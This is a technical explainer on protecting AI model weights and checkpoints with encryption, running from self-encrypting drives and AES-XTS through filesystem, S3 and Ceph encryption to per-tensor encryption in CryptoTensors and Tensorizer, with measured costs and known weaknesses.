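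The team considers these flaws very hard to exploit. Repeated tweaks reveal where identical data occurs but not what it is, and some of those patterns remain after an erasure. Trained weights rarely repeat the same 16 bytes, so a thief would mostly learn where a checkpoint contains padding or empty space.

The team also tested the random numbers that Opal drives must supply to the host on request. They took 1 MB from each drive, counted how often each of the 256 byte values occurred, and calculated

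$$\chi^2 = \sum_{b=0}^{255} \frac{(O_b - E)^2}{E}$$

where $O_b$ is the count for value $b$ and $E$, about 4,000, is the count to expect if all values are equally likely. A drive failed if its result was one that a perfect generator would exceed only 10 percent of the time, which here means above about 284.

Seven drives failed. About four of 38 perfect generators would also fail at this loose threshold by chance, but chance can't explain most of these results. The two Lenovo drives returned a repeating sequence of values from 0 to 32. On one SanDisk drive, a single byte value came up about twice as often as most others, which alone adds roughly 4,000 to $\chi^2$. Three more drives had clearly uneven counts. The seventh failure is less certain because the paper's text lists a Samsung drive, but its table marks a SanDisk drive.

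These failures don't prove that the data keys are weak, because the specification leaves open whether a drive generates its keys the same way it generates these random numbers. If the Lenovo drives do, a thief could guess their keys. Brož and colleagues found no software that makes keys from these numbers and decided that LUKS2 should not use them.

The remaining problems mostly concern control of the drive:

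- LUKS2 could not use three of the 38 drives, because their firmware couldn't set up the locking range it needs.
- No drive offered secure messaging, which encrypts the connection between the host and the drive. Someone who taps that connection can therefore record the unlocking password.
- In theory, 24 drives had a mode in which the drive's administrator can erase a range but not unlock it. Only 14 of them worked with LUKS2 in this mode.
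- One Crucial drive handled a change of sector size wrongly, which could have left part of a range unencrypted. Its manufacturer, Micron, has fixed this.
- One SanDisk model had PSIDs that ran in sequence, so someone who knew one could work out others from the same batch and wipe those drives.

The results apply only partly to a training cluster. All 38 drives are laptop and desktop models, some bought second-hand and some more than ten years old, while data-centre drives run different firmware and often follow the Ruby or Enterprise specification instead of Opal. But several of the manufacturers make both kinds, and many of the faults were basic errors in following a published standard. An Opal label is therefore weak evidence that a drive encrypts correctly.

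### The limits of AES-XTS

Even a drive that implements AES-XTS correctly can't detect altered data, and neither can dm-crypt in its usual setup. XTS also encrypts the same data in the same sector to the same ciphertext every time, so someone who copies an encrypted disk on two days can see which 16-byte blocks changed. This is a realistic risk for a cloud volume, because the provider can copy it at any time.

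There is also a limit on how much data one key should encrypt. XTS combines each plaintext block $P$ with its tweak $T$ before applying AES. Somewhere on a large volume, two blocks may happen to give the same combination:

$$P \oplus T = P' \oplus T'$$

An attacker who knows both plaintexts can then calculate $T \oplus T' = P \oplus P'$. To plant a chosen text $M$ in the second block, the attacker gets the system to write $M \oplus T \oplus T'$ to the first block and reads the resulting ciphertext. XORing this with $T \oplus T'$ gives a ciphertext that decrypts to $M$ in the second block.

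Brož and Sedláček estimate the chance of such a match among $n$ blocks under one key as $n^2/2^{128}$. The table applies their formula to several sizes (1 TiB is $2^{40}$ bytes, and 1 PiB is 1,024 TiB).

| Data under one key | Blocks of 16 bytes | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TiB | $2^{36}$ | 1 in 72 quadrillion ($2^{-56}$) |
| 20 TB, one drive of the example archive | $2^{40.2}$ | 1 in 218 trillion |
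| 256 TiB | $2^{44}$ | 1 in 1.1 trillion ($2^{-40}$) |
| 1 PiB | $2^{46}$ | 1 in 69 billion ($2^{-36}$) |
| 10 PB, the whole example archive | $2^{49.2}$ | 1 in 870 million |

The paper prints $2^{-53}$ for 1 TiB, but this looks like a slip, since its own formula gives $2^{-56}$.

The IEEE 1619 standard, which defines XTS, used to limit each key to $2^{64}$ blocks, or about 295 exabytes, which NIST considered very difficult to reach. The draft that Brož and Sedláček discuss lowered the limit to between $2^{36}$ and $2^{44}$ blocks. A 1 PiB volume would therefore need between four and 1,024 keys, depending on the limit chosen. CHIPS Alliance (2025), a group that develops open-source chip designs, gives the limit in the final 2025 edition as $2^{44}$ blocks, or 256 TiB. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announced a draft revision of the agency's own guidance that adopts this edition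 and clarifies the limits on each key. The comment period ended on 16 October 2026.

The example archive already stays within the limit if each of its 500 drives encrypts 20 TB under its own key. The limit matters more when dm-crypt treats a large disk array or network volume as a single disk. An operator can split the space into volumes of at most 256 TiB, each with its own key. A 10 PB archive needs 36 of them. Software could also switch keys within one volume. Brož and Sedláček suggest either starting a new key every $2^{44}$ blocks or rotating through a fixed set of keys from one sector to the next.

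They also question how much the limit helps. A thief with a stolen drive can't carry out the attack, which requires getting the system to write chosen data and then changing the ciphertext. An attacker who saves copies of the volume over a long period may collect far more blocks than it holds at any one time, so a limit based on volume size may not be enough. The odds in the table are also tiny. For most operators, the reason to follow the limit will be compliance.

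### What it costs to detect changes

To detect changes, the system has to store a tag for every sector, and ordinary drives have no room for the tags. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption* (Brož, Patočka and Matyáš, 2018) introduces a software solution called dm-integrity. This addition to Linux works below dm-crypt and stores the tags in sectors reserved among the data sectors.

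With AES-GCM, the 28 bytes of IV and tag for each 4,096-byte sector take up 0.68 percent of the disk, or 68 TB of the 10 PB archive. If an application encrypted the same archive in 1 MiB pieces, the IVs and tags would take 267 GB.

The extra writing is a bigger drawback than the extra space. A sector and its tag are in different places on the disk, so a power cut between the two writes would leave them mismatched, and the system would reject good data. To prevent this, dm-integrity writes both to a journal first, then copies them to their final positions. In the example cluster, each node would write its 13.7 GB share of a checkpoint twice.

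AES-GCM also suits disks poorly. The software has to choose a new random IV for every sector write, and a 12-byte IV may be too short to avoid repeats on a disk with trillions of sectors. As with a whole checkpoint, the tags can't be used to detect that someone has put back an old sector along with its old tag.

### Key Per I/O and OCP L.O.C.K.

A locking range ties each data key to a fixed part of the drive. Key Per I/O, a newer TCG specification for NVMe drives, lets the host supply the keys and choose one for every read and write. The host loads keys into the drive's memory, which typically holds a few hundred to a few thousand, and marks each request with the number of the key to use. The drive loses these data keys when the power goes off.

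With Key Per I/O, a storage server could give each of the 714 archived checkpoints its own key and load only the keys that current jobs need. Destroying a checkpoint's key would erase only that checkpoint. Encryption still happens inside the drive, so root on the server can read any data whose key is loaded. The keys and plaintext also cross the connection to the drive, and Hibbard recommends encrypting that connection separately.

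Cloud providers usually destroy old drives because they don't trust cryptographic erase, according to CHIPS Alliance. OCP L.O.C.K. is designed to protect keys from the drive's own firmware. Only a separate security block called Caliptra can read the data keys and load them into the encryption circuit, which should protect the keys even if a thief runs altered firmware on a stolen drive.

Caliptra can recover a data key only with both a key that the data's owner controls and a secret that the drive stores partly in flash memory and partly in fuses on the chip. Destroying either part of the secret makes all the data keys unrecoverable, and the drive can report this state. The operator can also require another key from a remote KMS. That key reaches the drive encrypted, so the server can't read it.

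Development of L.O.C.K. was well advanced by late 2026, but certification was not finished. Version 1.0 of the specification came out in September 2025, and a month later CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced Caliptra 2.1, the first hardware design to include L.O.C.K. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in storage products. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed an October 2026 Samsung talk on how L.O.C.K. could meet FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, and described the compliance work as ongoing.

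Buyers need to check which version of Caliptra a controller complies with, because L.O.C.K. needs version 2.1 or later. StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026) describes a ScaleFlux controller for AI storage that complies with Caliptra 2.0 and is due to reach its first customers for testing in late 2026.

L.O.C.K. mixes each key from the host with the drive's internal secret, so that destroying the secret erases the data. A rule in Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for security products, currently forbids this mixing, so a L.O.C.K. drive that has to meet the rule can't offer Key Per I/O.

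### Checking a drive and combining both methods

Before relying on a self-encrypting drive, an operator should confirm that it follows the Opal, Ruby or Enterprise specification and that the manufacturer still updates its firmware. The locking range should cover every sector that will hold data. A technician can then test the lock by disconnecting a configured drive completely, attaching it to another computer and trying to read it. Restarting a server away from the data centre's network shows whether it would unlock itself if stolen.

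Erasure is also worth testing on a sample drive by writing a known pattern, replacing the data key and reading the sectors back. The result should be zeros or random-looking bytes. Brož and colleagues have released their Opal tests as open-source software. The tests reset the drive, so they suit drives that hold nothing of value.

These checks can't reveal every firmware flaw, which is the main reason to run dm-crypt on a self-encrypting drive. If the drive's encryption fails, a thief still gets only dm-crypt's ciphertext. The drive's encryption also covers data that dm-crypt misses, such as a cache partition someone forgot to include. The drive's erase command makes old LUKS headers in the spare areas unreadable too.

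Brož and colleagues suggest combining drive and software encryption for uses that need high security, and they have added Opal support to LUKS2 so that a single passphrase can unlock both layers. However, anyone who steals that passphrase can also unlock both. An operator who wants two separate barriers can keep the drive's password and the LUKS passphrase on different key servers, with different administrators.

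## Encrypting in the filesystem or the object store

Filesystems and object stores track files, and often who is requesting them, so they can give each file, directory or model its own key and refuse to decrypt data for some callers. A drive stores numbered sectors with no record of which file each one belongs to, so drive-level encryption usually puts a whole partition or locking range under one key.

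How much encryption at this layer helps depends on where the data is decrypted. Some filesystems decrypt it on the compute node. With Amazon S3's server-side options, the storage service decrypts it, so the protection depends on the permissions that S3 checks beforehand.

### Per-file keys in Linux fscrypt

fscrypt is the part of the Linux kernel that lets filesystems encrypt individual directories. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, it works with ext4 and two other filesystems for local storage, and with the network filesystem CephFS. An administrator marks an empty directory as encrypted and loads a master key. The kernel then encrypts every file that a program creates there. It can't encrypt existing files in place, and if someone moves an old checkpoint into the directory, the original plaintext may remain recoverable from the drive's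 free space.

For each new file, the kernel generates a random 16-byte number, called a nonce, and stores it with the file. It calculates the file's data key from the nonce and the master key:

$$K_{\text{file}} = \text{HKDF-SHA512}(K_{\text{master}},\ \text{label} \parallel \text{nonce})$$

HKDF is a one-way function, so a thief who learns one file's key can't use it to calculate the master key or the keys of other files. But anyone with the master key can calculate all the file keys, because the nonces are not secret.

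By default, fscrypt encrypts file contents with AES-XTS and sets the tweak from each block's position in the file. The kernel developers have not added a mode that detects altered data, because it is hard to make room for the authentication tags. Using a separate key for each file limits how much data each key encrypts. If every node in the example cluster writes its share of a checkpoint as one file, no key encrypts more than 13.7 GB, far below the 256 TiB limit for AES-XTS.

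File names are encrypted too, but sizes, permissions and timestamps stay readable. A single 2 TB file of 16-bit weights suggests a model with 1 trillion parameters, and the timestamps on a series of checkpoints show how often the run saves them.

The default encryption of file names also leaks slightly. If two names in the same directory start with the same 16 characters, their encrypted forms partly match. The prefix "checkpoint_step_" is 16 characters long, so someone with a copy of the disk could tell which files belong to the same series. A newer option for file names, AES-256-HCTR2, avoids this.

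### Per-dataset keys in ZFS

ZFS is a filesystem that also manages the drives beneath it. It divides a pool of drives into datasets, each with its own settings, and can encrypt each dataset separately. A master key encrypts the data, and a user key, which can be a passphrase, encrypts the master key. By default, a nested dataset uses its parent's user key, so one key can unlock a whole group.

According to FreeBSD's *zfs-load-key* manual page, ZFS encrypts file contents, directory listings and permissions, among other data. It therefore hides more than fscrypt, but it leaves file sizes and the names of datasets and snapshots readable. If an operator names a dataset after an unreleased model, anyone who steals the drives can read that name.

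ZFS can also detect tampering. It normally stores a 256-bit checksum for each block, but for encrypted data it uses half of that space for a 128-bit authentication tag. Because ZFS manages both the data and its checksums, it doesn't need the separate tag area that dm-integrity adds to a disk.

Administrators don't need to load a dataset's key to check the dataset for errors, rebuild it after a drive failure or delete it, which makes this approach suitable for an archive. The operator of the example cluster could keep each model's checkpoints in a separate dataset and leave most of the datasets locked, and staff could still replace failed drives.

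ZFS compresses data before encrypting it, so encryption doesn't prevent compression. However, the compressed size can reveal something about the contents. An attacker who can insert chosen text next to a secret and watch the size change may be able to guess the secret piece by piece. Outsiders rarely have that opportunity with a training job's checkpoints.

ZFS decrypts data on the machine that has the drives. On a compute node's local drive, this protects the data about as well as fscrypt does. On a storage server that shares files with the nodes, it amounts to server-side encryption, so the operator has to encrypt the network connection separately.

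### Lustre and IBM Storage Scale

A parallel filesystem spreads each file over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at full speed. Large clusters commonly use Lustre, which is open source, or IBM Storage Scale, formerly called GPFS. Both can encrypt files on the compute node, which is a client of the storage servers.

Lustre uses fscrypt to encrypt files on the client, and only the clients need keys. Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2024), a presentation by the company that leads Lustre's development, reports that version 2.14 introduced encryption of file contents. Version 2.15 added encryption of file names. In *lustre*, a set of design documents for the feature, Buisson (2020) explains that the servers receive encrypted data and write it to disk unchanged. An intruder who can read all of a Lustre server's memory therefore can't read the files.

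File contents also cross the network as ciphertext, but file sizes, permissions and timestamps aren't encrypted. The node's page cache holds plaintext. Someone without the key can't open a file but can delete it if the permissions allow.

The biggest drawback for a training cluster is that fscrypt doesn't let a program read a file's ciphertext without the key, so a backup tool needs the key and receives plaintext. To copy checkpoints from Lustre to the example archive, the operator would have to trust the copying machine with the keys and encrypt the data again at the other end. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2023) described a prototype that copies the ciphertext together with the information needed to restore it, meant to let administrators make backups without asking users for their keys. The fscrypt developers were less interested, because they mainly work on phones and laptops,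 where backups normally start from plaintext.

A Lustre deployment may encrypt data on the server rather than on the nodes, as the managed Lustre service from AWS, Amazon's cloud company, does. According to AWS's *Data encryption in Amazon FSx for Lustre*, the service encrypts stored data automatically and encrypts network traffic to the types of AWS server that support it.

**IBM Storage Scale.** Storage Scale wraps its file keys instead of deriving them. Each file gets its own data key, which the software wraps under a master key and stores in the file's metadata (Gerrard, Bolinches and colleagues, 2024, *IBM Storage Scale*). A separate key server gives the master key only to nodes with a valid certificate, and those nodes keep it in memory. If different people run the storage cluster and the key server, even an administrator with full control of the cluster can't change who gets the keys.

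When a program creates a file, IBM Storage Scale uses rules set by the administrator to determine whether to encrypt it. Unlike fscrypt, Storage Scale leaves file names readable. IBM also sells storage servers with self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything, including file names, and an operator can use both methods together.

The blog post *GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants* shows why separate keys are useful on a shared filesystem. The writer gave two client clusters a directory each, encrypted under different keys, then deliberately misconfigured the access rules so that one cluster could open the other's directory. That cluster could see the name and size of the file inside but could not read its contents. The post warns that IBM may not support clients that lack some of a filesystem's keys.

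Gerrard and colleagues explain that encryption on the node sends ciphertext over the network, while server-level encryption sends decrypted data. They also suggest at one point that server-level encryption might be better for an operator who worries about eavesdroppers, but this looks like a mistake. IBM's *Using AFM with encryption*, written for an older version, warns that even with encryption on the node, metadata and message headers travel unencrypted unless the operator also turns on encrypted connections.

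The same IBM page describes an exception for caches. Active File Management (AFM) keeps copies of one site's files at another site, for example close to a group of accelerators. The home site decrypts the files before sending them, and the cache site encrypts them again only if the operator has enabled encryption there too. Training data that is encrypted on disk at both sites can therefore travel between them as plaintext unless the connection between the two clusters is encrypted.

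CephFS, the filesystem of the open-source storage system Ceph, also uses fscrypt. Ceph's documentation for a development version describes an arrangement much like Lustre's, in which encryption happens entirely on the client and nobody can make backups without the key. The table compares the five systems.

| System | Machine that decrypts | Metadata readable without the key | File contents on the storage network |
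|---|---|---|---|
| fscrypt on a local drive | The machine with the drive | Sizes, permissions, timestamps | Plaintext if the machine shares files |
| ZFS | The machine with the drives | Sizes, dataset and snapshot names | Plaintext if the machine shares files |
| Lustre with client-side encryption | Compute node | Sizes, permissions, timestamps | Ciphertext |
| Storage Scale with file encryption | Compute node | Names, sizes, permissions, timestamps | Ciphertext, but plaintext between AFM sites |
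| CephFS with fscrypt | Compute node | Sizes, permissions, timestamps, snapshot names | Ciphertext |

"Plaintext" in the last column assumes that the operator has not encrypted the connection separately.

### Three ways to encrypt in Amazon S3

Amazon S3 stores objects in containers called buckets. It offers three main kinds of server-side encryption, which differ in who controls the keys. In each of the following traces, a node in the example cluster uploads one file of a checkpoint and later downloads it.

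**Keys managed by S3 (SSE-S3).** The node sends the file over an encrypted connection, and S3 checks that the caller may write to the bucket. S3 generates a data key, encrypts the file and stores it with a wrapped copy of the key. For a download, S3 checks that the caller may read the object, unwraps the key, decrypts the file and sends it. The caller needs no permission to use a key and can't tell from the contents that S3 encrypted them. AWS has applied SSE-S3 to all new uploads since 5 January 2023, unless the customer chooses another option.

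**Keys in a KMS (SSE-KMS).** Here the wrapping key is in AWS's key management service, and the caller needs permission to use it as well as permission to use the bucket. An upload goes as follows:

1. S3 asks the KMS for a data key, and the KMS checks that the caller may request one.
2. The KMS returns the data key in two forms, one readable and one wrapped.
3. S3 encrypts the file, erases the readable key from memory and stores the wrapped key with the file.

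When a caller downloads an object, S3 sends the object's wrapped key to the KMS. If the caller has permission to decrypt with the wrapping key, the KMS returns the data key and S3 decrypts the object. S3 also sends the object's full name with each request, and the KMS ties the wrapped key to that name. The name appears in the audit log, so the operator can see which object each request was for.

Large files are usually uploaded in pieces, which AWS calls a multipart upload. This requires permission to decrypt as well as to create data keys. The operator therefore can't use key permissions alone to let a job write large checkpoints but not read them, and has to block the reads with the bucket's own rules.

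**Keys sent with each request (SSE-C).** The node generates a key and sends it with the file. S3 encrypts the file and then discards the key, so the node must send the same key again to download the file. According to AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)*, the customer must track which key belongs to which object, and losing the key means losing the object. S3 accepts these requests only over HTTPS, and AWS advises customers to discard any key sent over HTTP.

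SSE-C keeps the key out of AWS's storage, but S3 still has both the key and the plaintext during every upload and download. A customer who doesn't trust AWS with plaintext gains little from SSE-C.

### A bucket opened by mistake

Suppose the operator of the example cluster keeps the 2 TB weights file in an S3 bucket. To share a small evaluation dataset from the same bucket, a researcher turns off the setting that blocks public access and writes a rule that lets anyone read every object.

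SSE-S3 encrypts model weights on Amazon's drives, but S3 decrypts them for any reader the bucket's access rules allow. If those rules allow public reads, anyone who finds the bucket can download the decrypted weights.

With SSE-KMS, the download fails. S3 rejects anonymous requests for these objects because it requires a signature from a known account. A stranger could sign the request with their own AWS account, but the wrapping key's policy does not list that account, so the KMS does not unwrap the data key. The researcher would have to make a separate mistake in the key's policy to expose the weights.

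Encryption in the object store works best with a wrapping key that the customer creates and manages. If the customer doesn't specify one, S3 uses a key that AWS manages, and its policy allows everyone in the customer's account who may use S3 to use the key. This keeps outsiders from reading the weights, but it doesn't stop an employee who is given access to the bucket by mistake.

Stolen credentials can pass both checks. The training job needs to load checkpoints, so its role (the AWS identity it runs under) can read the bucket and decrypt with the wrapping key. A thief who copies the role's credentials from a node can send the same request as the job. S3 checks that the role may read the object, the KMS checks that it may use the key, and the thief receives plaintext. The audit log records an ordinary download by the training job, although the caller's network address may look unusual.

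Presigned links cause a similar problem. An S3 user can create a temporary link that lets anyone download an object with that user's permissions. If a researcher with permission to decrypt the weights posts such a link, strangers can download the decrypted weights until the link expires, even though the object is encrypted with SSE-KMS. Microsoft's 2023 leak came from a similar link.

| Caller | SSE-S3 | SSE-KMS, customer-managed key | SSE-C |
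|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor to the open bucket | Gets the weights | Refused | Refused without the key |
| Stranger with an AWS account | Gets the weights | Refused | Refused without the key |
| Holder of an authorised researcher's presigned link | Gets the weights | Gets the weights | Refused without the key |
| Thief with the training job's credentials | Gets the weights | Gets the weights | Refused without the key |

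The protection from SSE-C, which looks strongest in this table, depends on where the training job gets its key. If the job's credentials also give access to the operator's store of SSE-C keys, the thief can fetch the key too.

Separate wrapping keys for each model limit the damage here too, if each job's role can use only one of them. The permissions can also require that requests come from the cluster's own network, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere, though an attacker who stays on the node can still use them.

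### KMS limits and Bucket Keys

SSE-KMS normally needs a call to the KMS for every request to an encrypted object. This hardly matters for a few large files, but training jobs often read data as many small files, called shards. AWS limits how many calls each account can make per second in each region. The default is 10,000 in most regions, 20,000 in six others and 100,000 in the largest (AWS, *Request quotas*). AWS doubled the quotas in July 2024, raising the limit in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland from 50,000 to 100,000 (AWS, 2024).

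The example cluster could exceed any of these limits. If each of its 1,024 nodes opens 10 shards per second, the cluster makes 10,240 calls per second, which is over the limit in most regions. At 100 shards per second per node, it makes 102,400 calls per second and exceeds the highest default. The KMS then rejects the excess calls with an error (AWS, 2025), and the affected reads fail until the software tries again. Other programs in the same account and region share the quota, so a busy training job can interrupt an unrelated service that needs to decrypt data.

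Larger shards reduce the problem. A 30 TB dataset in 1 MB shards needs 30 million calls for one full pass, which takes at least 50 minutes at the quota of 10,000 calls per second. With 100 MB shards, it needs 300,000 calls, or 30 seconds at the quota, if the software reads each shard with a single request.

Programs often read large files in many parts, and each partial read is also a request. If the nodes reload the 14 TB checkpoint in 8 MiB pieces, they send about 1.7 million requests. The quota alone would then make the restart take at least 167 seconds in most regions and 17 seconds in the largest ones.

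The usual solution is the S3 Bucket Keys feature. The KMS issues a temporary key for the bucket, and S3 uses it to create and recover the data keys of individual objects without calling the KMS each time. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, this can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent. The AWS Storage Blog reports that customers have saved more than $80 million in total since the feature launched in 2020.

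S3 fetches the temporary key at least once for each requester, so the saving depends on how many requesters the nodes count as. Nodes that use the same role with the same restrictions count as one. Even if every node in the example cluster had its own role, as long as all the objects shared one bucket-level key, S3 would need only about 1,024 calls each time the keys expired.

The operator gives up some control in return:

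- **Less detail in the audit log.** The KMS log names only the bucket and has far fewer entries. Without Bucket Keys, a thief who downloaded all 714 archived checkpoints would leave at least 714 entries, each naming an object. With them, there might be only one entry, for the bucket. S3 can log every download itself, but the operator has to turn this on.
- **Slower withdrawal of access.** While S3 has the temporary key, it doesn't ask the KMS whether the caller may still use the wrapping key. An operator who discovers a stolen role should therefore block it in the bucket's rules as well as in the key's policy.
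- **Coarser permissions.** A key policy can no longer limit a role to particular objects, because the KMS receives only the bucket's name. Policies that name objects stop working until the operator rewrites them.

Giving each model its own wrapping key avoids most of the loss in permissions, because S3 never shares a Bucket Key between objects that use different wrapping keys. A training dataset can use Bucket Keys while the weights, which have far fewer files, stay in a bucket without them. The operator then still gets a KMS log entry for every request to read the weights.

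Turning the feature on affects only new objects. To use it for existing ones, the operator can copy each object over itself.

### Why AWS turned off SSE-C by default

In April 2026, AWS began turning off SSE-C for new buckets and, according to its *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), for existing buckets in accounts that had no SSE-C objects. It left accounts that already used SSE-C unchanged. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* reports that the rollout finished that month in 37 regions, and lists Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates as exceptions.

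S3 now rejects new SSE-C uploads to the affected buckets. Customers who need SSE-C can turn it back on for each bucket, so scripts that create buckets and then upload with SSE-C need to turn it on before uploading.

AWS describes the change as a security best practice and says most customers have stopped using SSE-C because it is inflexible. Every person or service that reads an object needs its key, which makes sharing impractical. The April announcement, the FAQ and AWS's *Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types* (2025), which introduced the setting, do not mention ransomware.

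Ransomware may still have been a reason. In January 2025 the security company Halcyon reported that a group it called Codefinger was using SSE-C to extort AWS customers. An attacker with stolen credentials can overwrite each object with a copy encrypted under a key that only the attacker knows. S3 encrypts the copy and discards the key, so neither the owner nor AWS can recover the data without paying or restoring an older copy.

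The new default makes this attack harder because the attacker now needs permission to change the bucket's encryption settings, as well as to read and write objects. It doesn't protect existing buckets in accounts that already had SSE-C objects, but operators can block SSE-C on each of those buckets that doesn't need it. Blocking SSE-C doesn't replace backups, because an attacker can still delete the objects or overwrite them with files encrypted elsewhere.

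### Ceph's gateway and its disks

Organisations that run their own object store often use Ceph. Programs send S3-style requests to a gateway, which passes the objects to storage servers. Red Hat's *Encryption and Key Management*, a guide to the company's version of Ceph, describes encryption at the gateway and on the storage servers.

Ceph can encrypt the disks on its storage servers with dm-crypt and LUKS. This covers everything in the cluster, including files and virtual disks that don't pass through the gateway. This encryption is off by default. Ceph generates a random key for each disk and keeps it on its monitors, the servers that track the cluster's state.

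Ceph uses the older LUKS1 format for compatibility. LUKS1 lacks the memory-hard key derivation that LUKS2 offers to slow password guessing, but this matters little when the secret is a random key.

The gateway can instead encrypt each object before passing it on. The storage servers and the network behind the gateway then handle only ciphertext, but an intruder on the gateway can still read the objects. The customer sends a key with each request, as in SSE-C, and must keep track of which key belongs to which object.

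An operator who relies on disk encryption also has to protect the internal network. Red Hat's guide contradicts itself about whether Ceph does this by default. One passage says Ceph has encrypted all network traffic by default since version 5, but another says the default mode only checks for accidental errors and lets an eavesdropper read everything sent after login. It is safest to set the encrypted mode explicitly and confirm that it is active.

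The connection between clients and the gateway can have a similar gap. Many installations use a load balancer to spread requests over several gateways. If TLS ends at the load balancer, traffic from there to the gateway is unencrypted, and an eavesdropper on that connection can read the objects. If customers send their own keys, the eavesdropper can read those too, and could save them and later decrypt any copies of the stored objects.

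## Encrypting weights and checkpoints in the application

Application-level encryption, which cloud companies call client-side encryption, closes gaps like the one between Ceph's load balancer and its gateway, because the data leaves the program as ciphertext. But the operator has to change the software that saves and loads models, and several storage features that need readable data stop working.

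A model's weights are divided into tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as one layer's weight matrix. Many developers store them in Safetensors, a file format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position, and the raw numbers follow. The header lets a loader fetch only the tensors it needs. If a program encrypted the whole file as one block, the loader would have to decrypt everything to read a single tensor. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by encrypting each tensor separately and leaving the header readable.

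### Saving and loading an encrypted checkpoint

Suppose a node in the example cluster saves its 13.7 GB share of a checkpoint in this format. The operator supplies a wrapping key and a signing key, and the software does the following:

1. It generates a random data key and a fresh IV (also called a nonce) for each tensor.
2. It encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM and keeps the tag separate from the ciphertext.
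3. It wraps the data key under the wrapping key, which needs another IV and produces another tag.
4. It puts the wrapped keys, IVs and tags in the header, together with the address of the key server and the rules for who may load the file.
5. It signs the header with Ed25519, a digital signature algorithm, and writes the file.

Because the IVs and tags go in the header, every tensor keeps its original size. The header grows by about 0.25 KB per tensor. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors, that comes to 178 KB in a file of about 65 GB.

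To load the file, the software first verifies the signature and checks any rules meant for the local machine. It then sends the header to the key server, which verifies the signature again, checks its own rules and releases the wrapping key. The loader decrypts each tensor when the program first accesses it and rejects the tensor if the tag doesn't match.

The signature catches some changes that the tags miss. AES-GCM can include extra text, such as the tensor's name, when it calculates a tag. The encryption code in version 0.2.3 of CryptoTensors, a later open-source implementation, leaves this text empty. An attacker could therefore swap two tensors of the same shape, along with their keys, IVs and tags, and every tag would still match. The swap would change the header, however, so the signature would no longer verify.

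Each signature covers only one file, however, and the example checkpoint has 1,024 files. The operator still needs a signed list of file hashes to detect whether someone has replaced one node's file with one from an earlier checkpoint.

The loader also uses the header to find the signing key. An attacker could sign a forged file with their own key and put that key's address in the header, so the loader needs its own list of trusted signing keys. The local rules give little protection against the machine's owner, who can alter the loader to skip them.

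A bigger weakness is that the key server sends nodes the wrapping key itself, which a KMS would normally keep. A node that loads one file can therefore unwrap the data keys of every other file that uses the same wrapping key.

Using a KMS to unwrap each tensor's key would avoid this but could be slow. If each of the 1,024 files held 1,000 tensors, loading the checkpoint would take about a million calls, or at least 102 seconds at AWS's usual limit of 10,000 per second. A compromise is to wrap the data keys of each file's tensors with a single file key, and have the KMS wrap only the file keys. The nodes then make 1,024 calls in total, and an intruder on one node gets the key to only one file.

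### What the readable header reveals

A thief without keys can still learn a model's architecture from the file's header. For example, Zhu and colleagues measured a tensor with the shape 151,936 × 1,024, where the first number is the model's vocabulary size and the second is the width of its internal vectors. Anyone familiar with Alibaba's Qwen models would recognise the family from the vocabulary size. The thief can also count the layers and calculate the exact number of parameters. In a full checkpoint, the names of the optimizer's tensors show which optimizer the developer uses.

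A readable header matters most for developers who keep their architectures secret. Storing the encrypted file on an encrypted drive hides the header from someone who steals the drive, but not from a storage administrator. A developer could also encrypt the header under its own key. This would take almost no time because the header is small, but ordinary Safetensors tools could no longer read it. One passage in the CryptoTensors documentation describes the whole header as encrypted, but the format it specifies requires readable text in the header. Operators should assume that anyone with the file can read the header.

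### How Tensorizer differs

Tensorizer is an open-source library from the cloud company CoreWeave for loading models quickly over a network. CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) gives an example in which a 20 GB model loads at about 5 GB per second. Tensorizer's encryption is simpler than CryptoTensors'. According to its *Tensor Encryption*, the library splits the weights into chunks of up to 2 MiB and encrypts each one with XSalsa20-Poly1305, a cipher that also produces a tag. All the chunks in a file share one key.

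| | CryptoTensors | Tensorizer |
|---|---|---|
| Data keys | One per tensor | One per file |
| Where the data key is kept | Wrapped, in the header | Wherever the user saves it, or derived from a passphrase |
| Readable without the key | Tensor names, shapes and formats, key server, access rules | Tensor names, shapes, formats and sizes, hashes |
| Detects altered metadata | Yes, with the signature | No |
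| Detects reordered or missing chunks | Yes, with the signed header | No |
| Unencrypted file where the user expects an encrypted one | Loads it | Rejects it |

Because a Tensorizer file isn't protected against reordering, someone with write access to it might be able to scramble the model without causing an error, though they still couldn't read it. An operator can detect such changes by signing a hash of the complete file and checking it before loading.

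Tensorizer does better in the last row of the table. CryptoTensors treats any file without encryption fields as an ordinary Safetensors file, so an attacker who can write to the store could replace an encrypted model with an unencrypted one of their own. The program that loads the weights should refuse files that lack a valid signature.

The newer version of CryptoTensors can also split tensors into 2 MiB chunks. It adds each chunk's number to the tensor's IV to get the chunk's IV, so a chunk in the wrong place fails its tag check. When several accelerators each need a slice of the same tensor, chunks let each process decrypt only the part it needs, whereas a single tag for the whole tensor would force every process to read all of it to check the tag.

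### The CryptoTensors measurements

Zhu and colleagues tested their prototype on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used one server with 512 GB of memory and a 10 TB hard disk, and repeated each measurement 20 times. They compared ordinary Safetensors files with fully encrypted ones, using both PyTorch, the most common framework for training models, and NumPy, a general library for numerical arrays.

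Saving took about 60 percent longer on average, or 62.0 percent in PyTorch and 61.3 percent in NumPy. These averages include saves that only went to memory. For files saved to disk, the figures in the paper work out to 73 percent for PyTorch and 68 percent for NumPy. The results for the largest model were:

| Operation with the 32-billion-parameter model | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Save to disk, PyTorch | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
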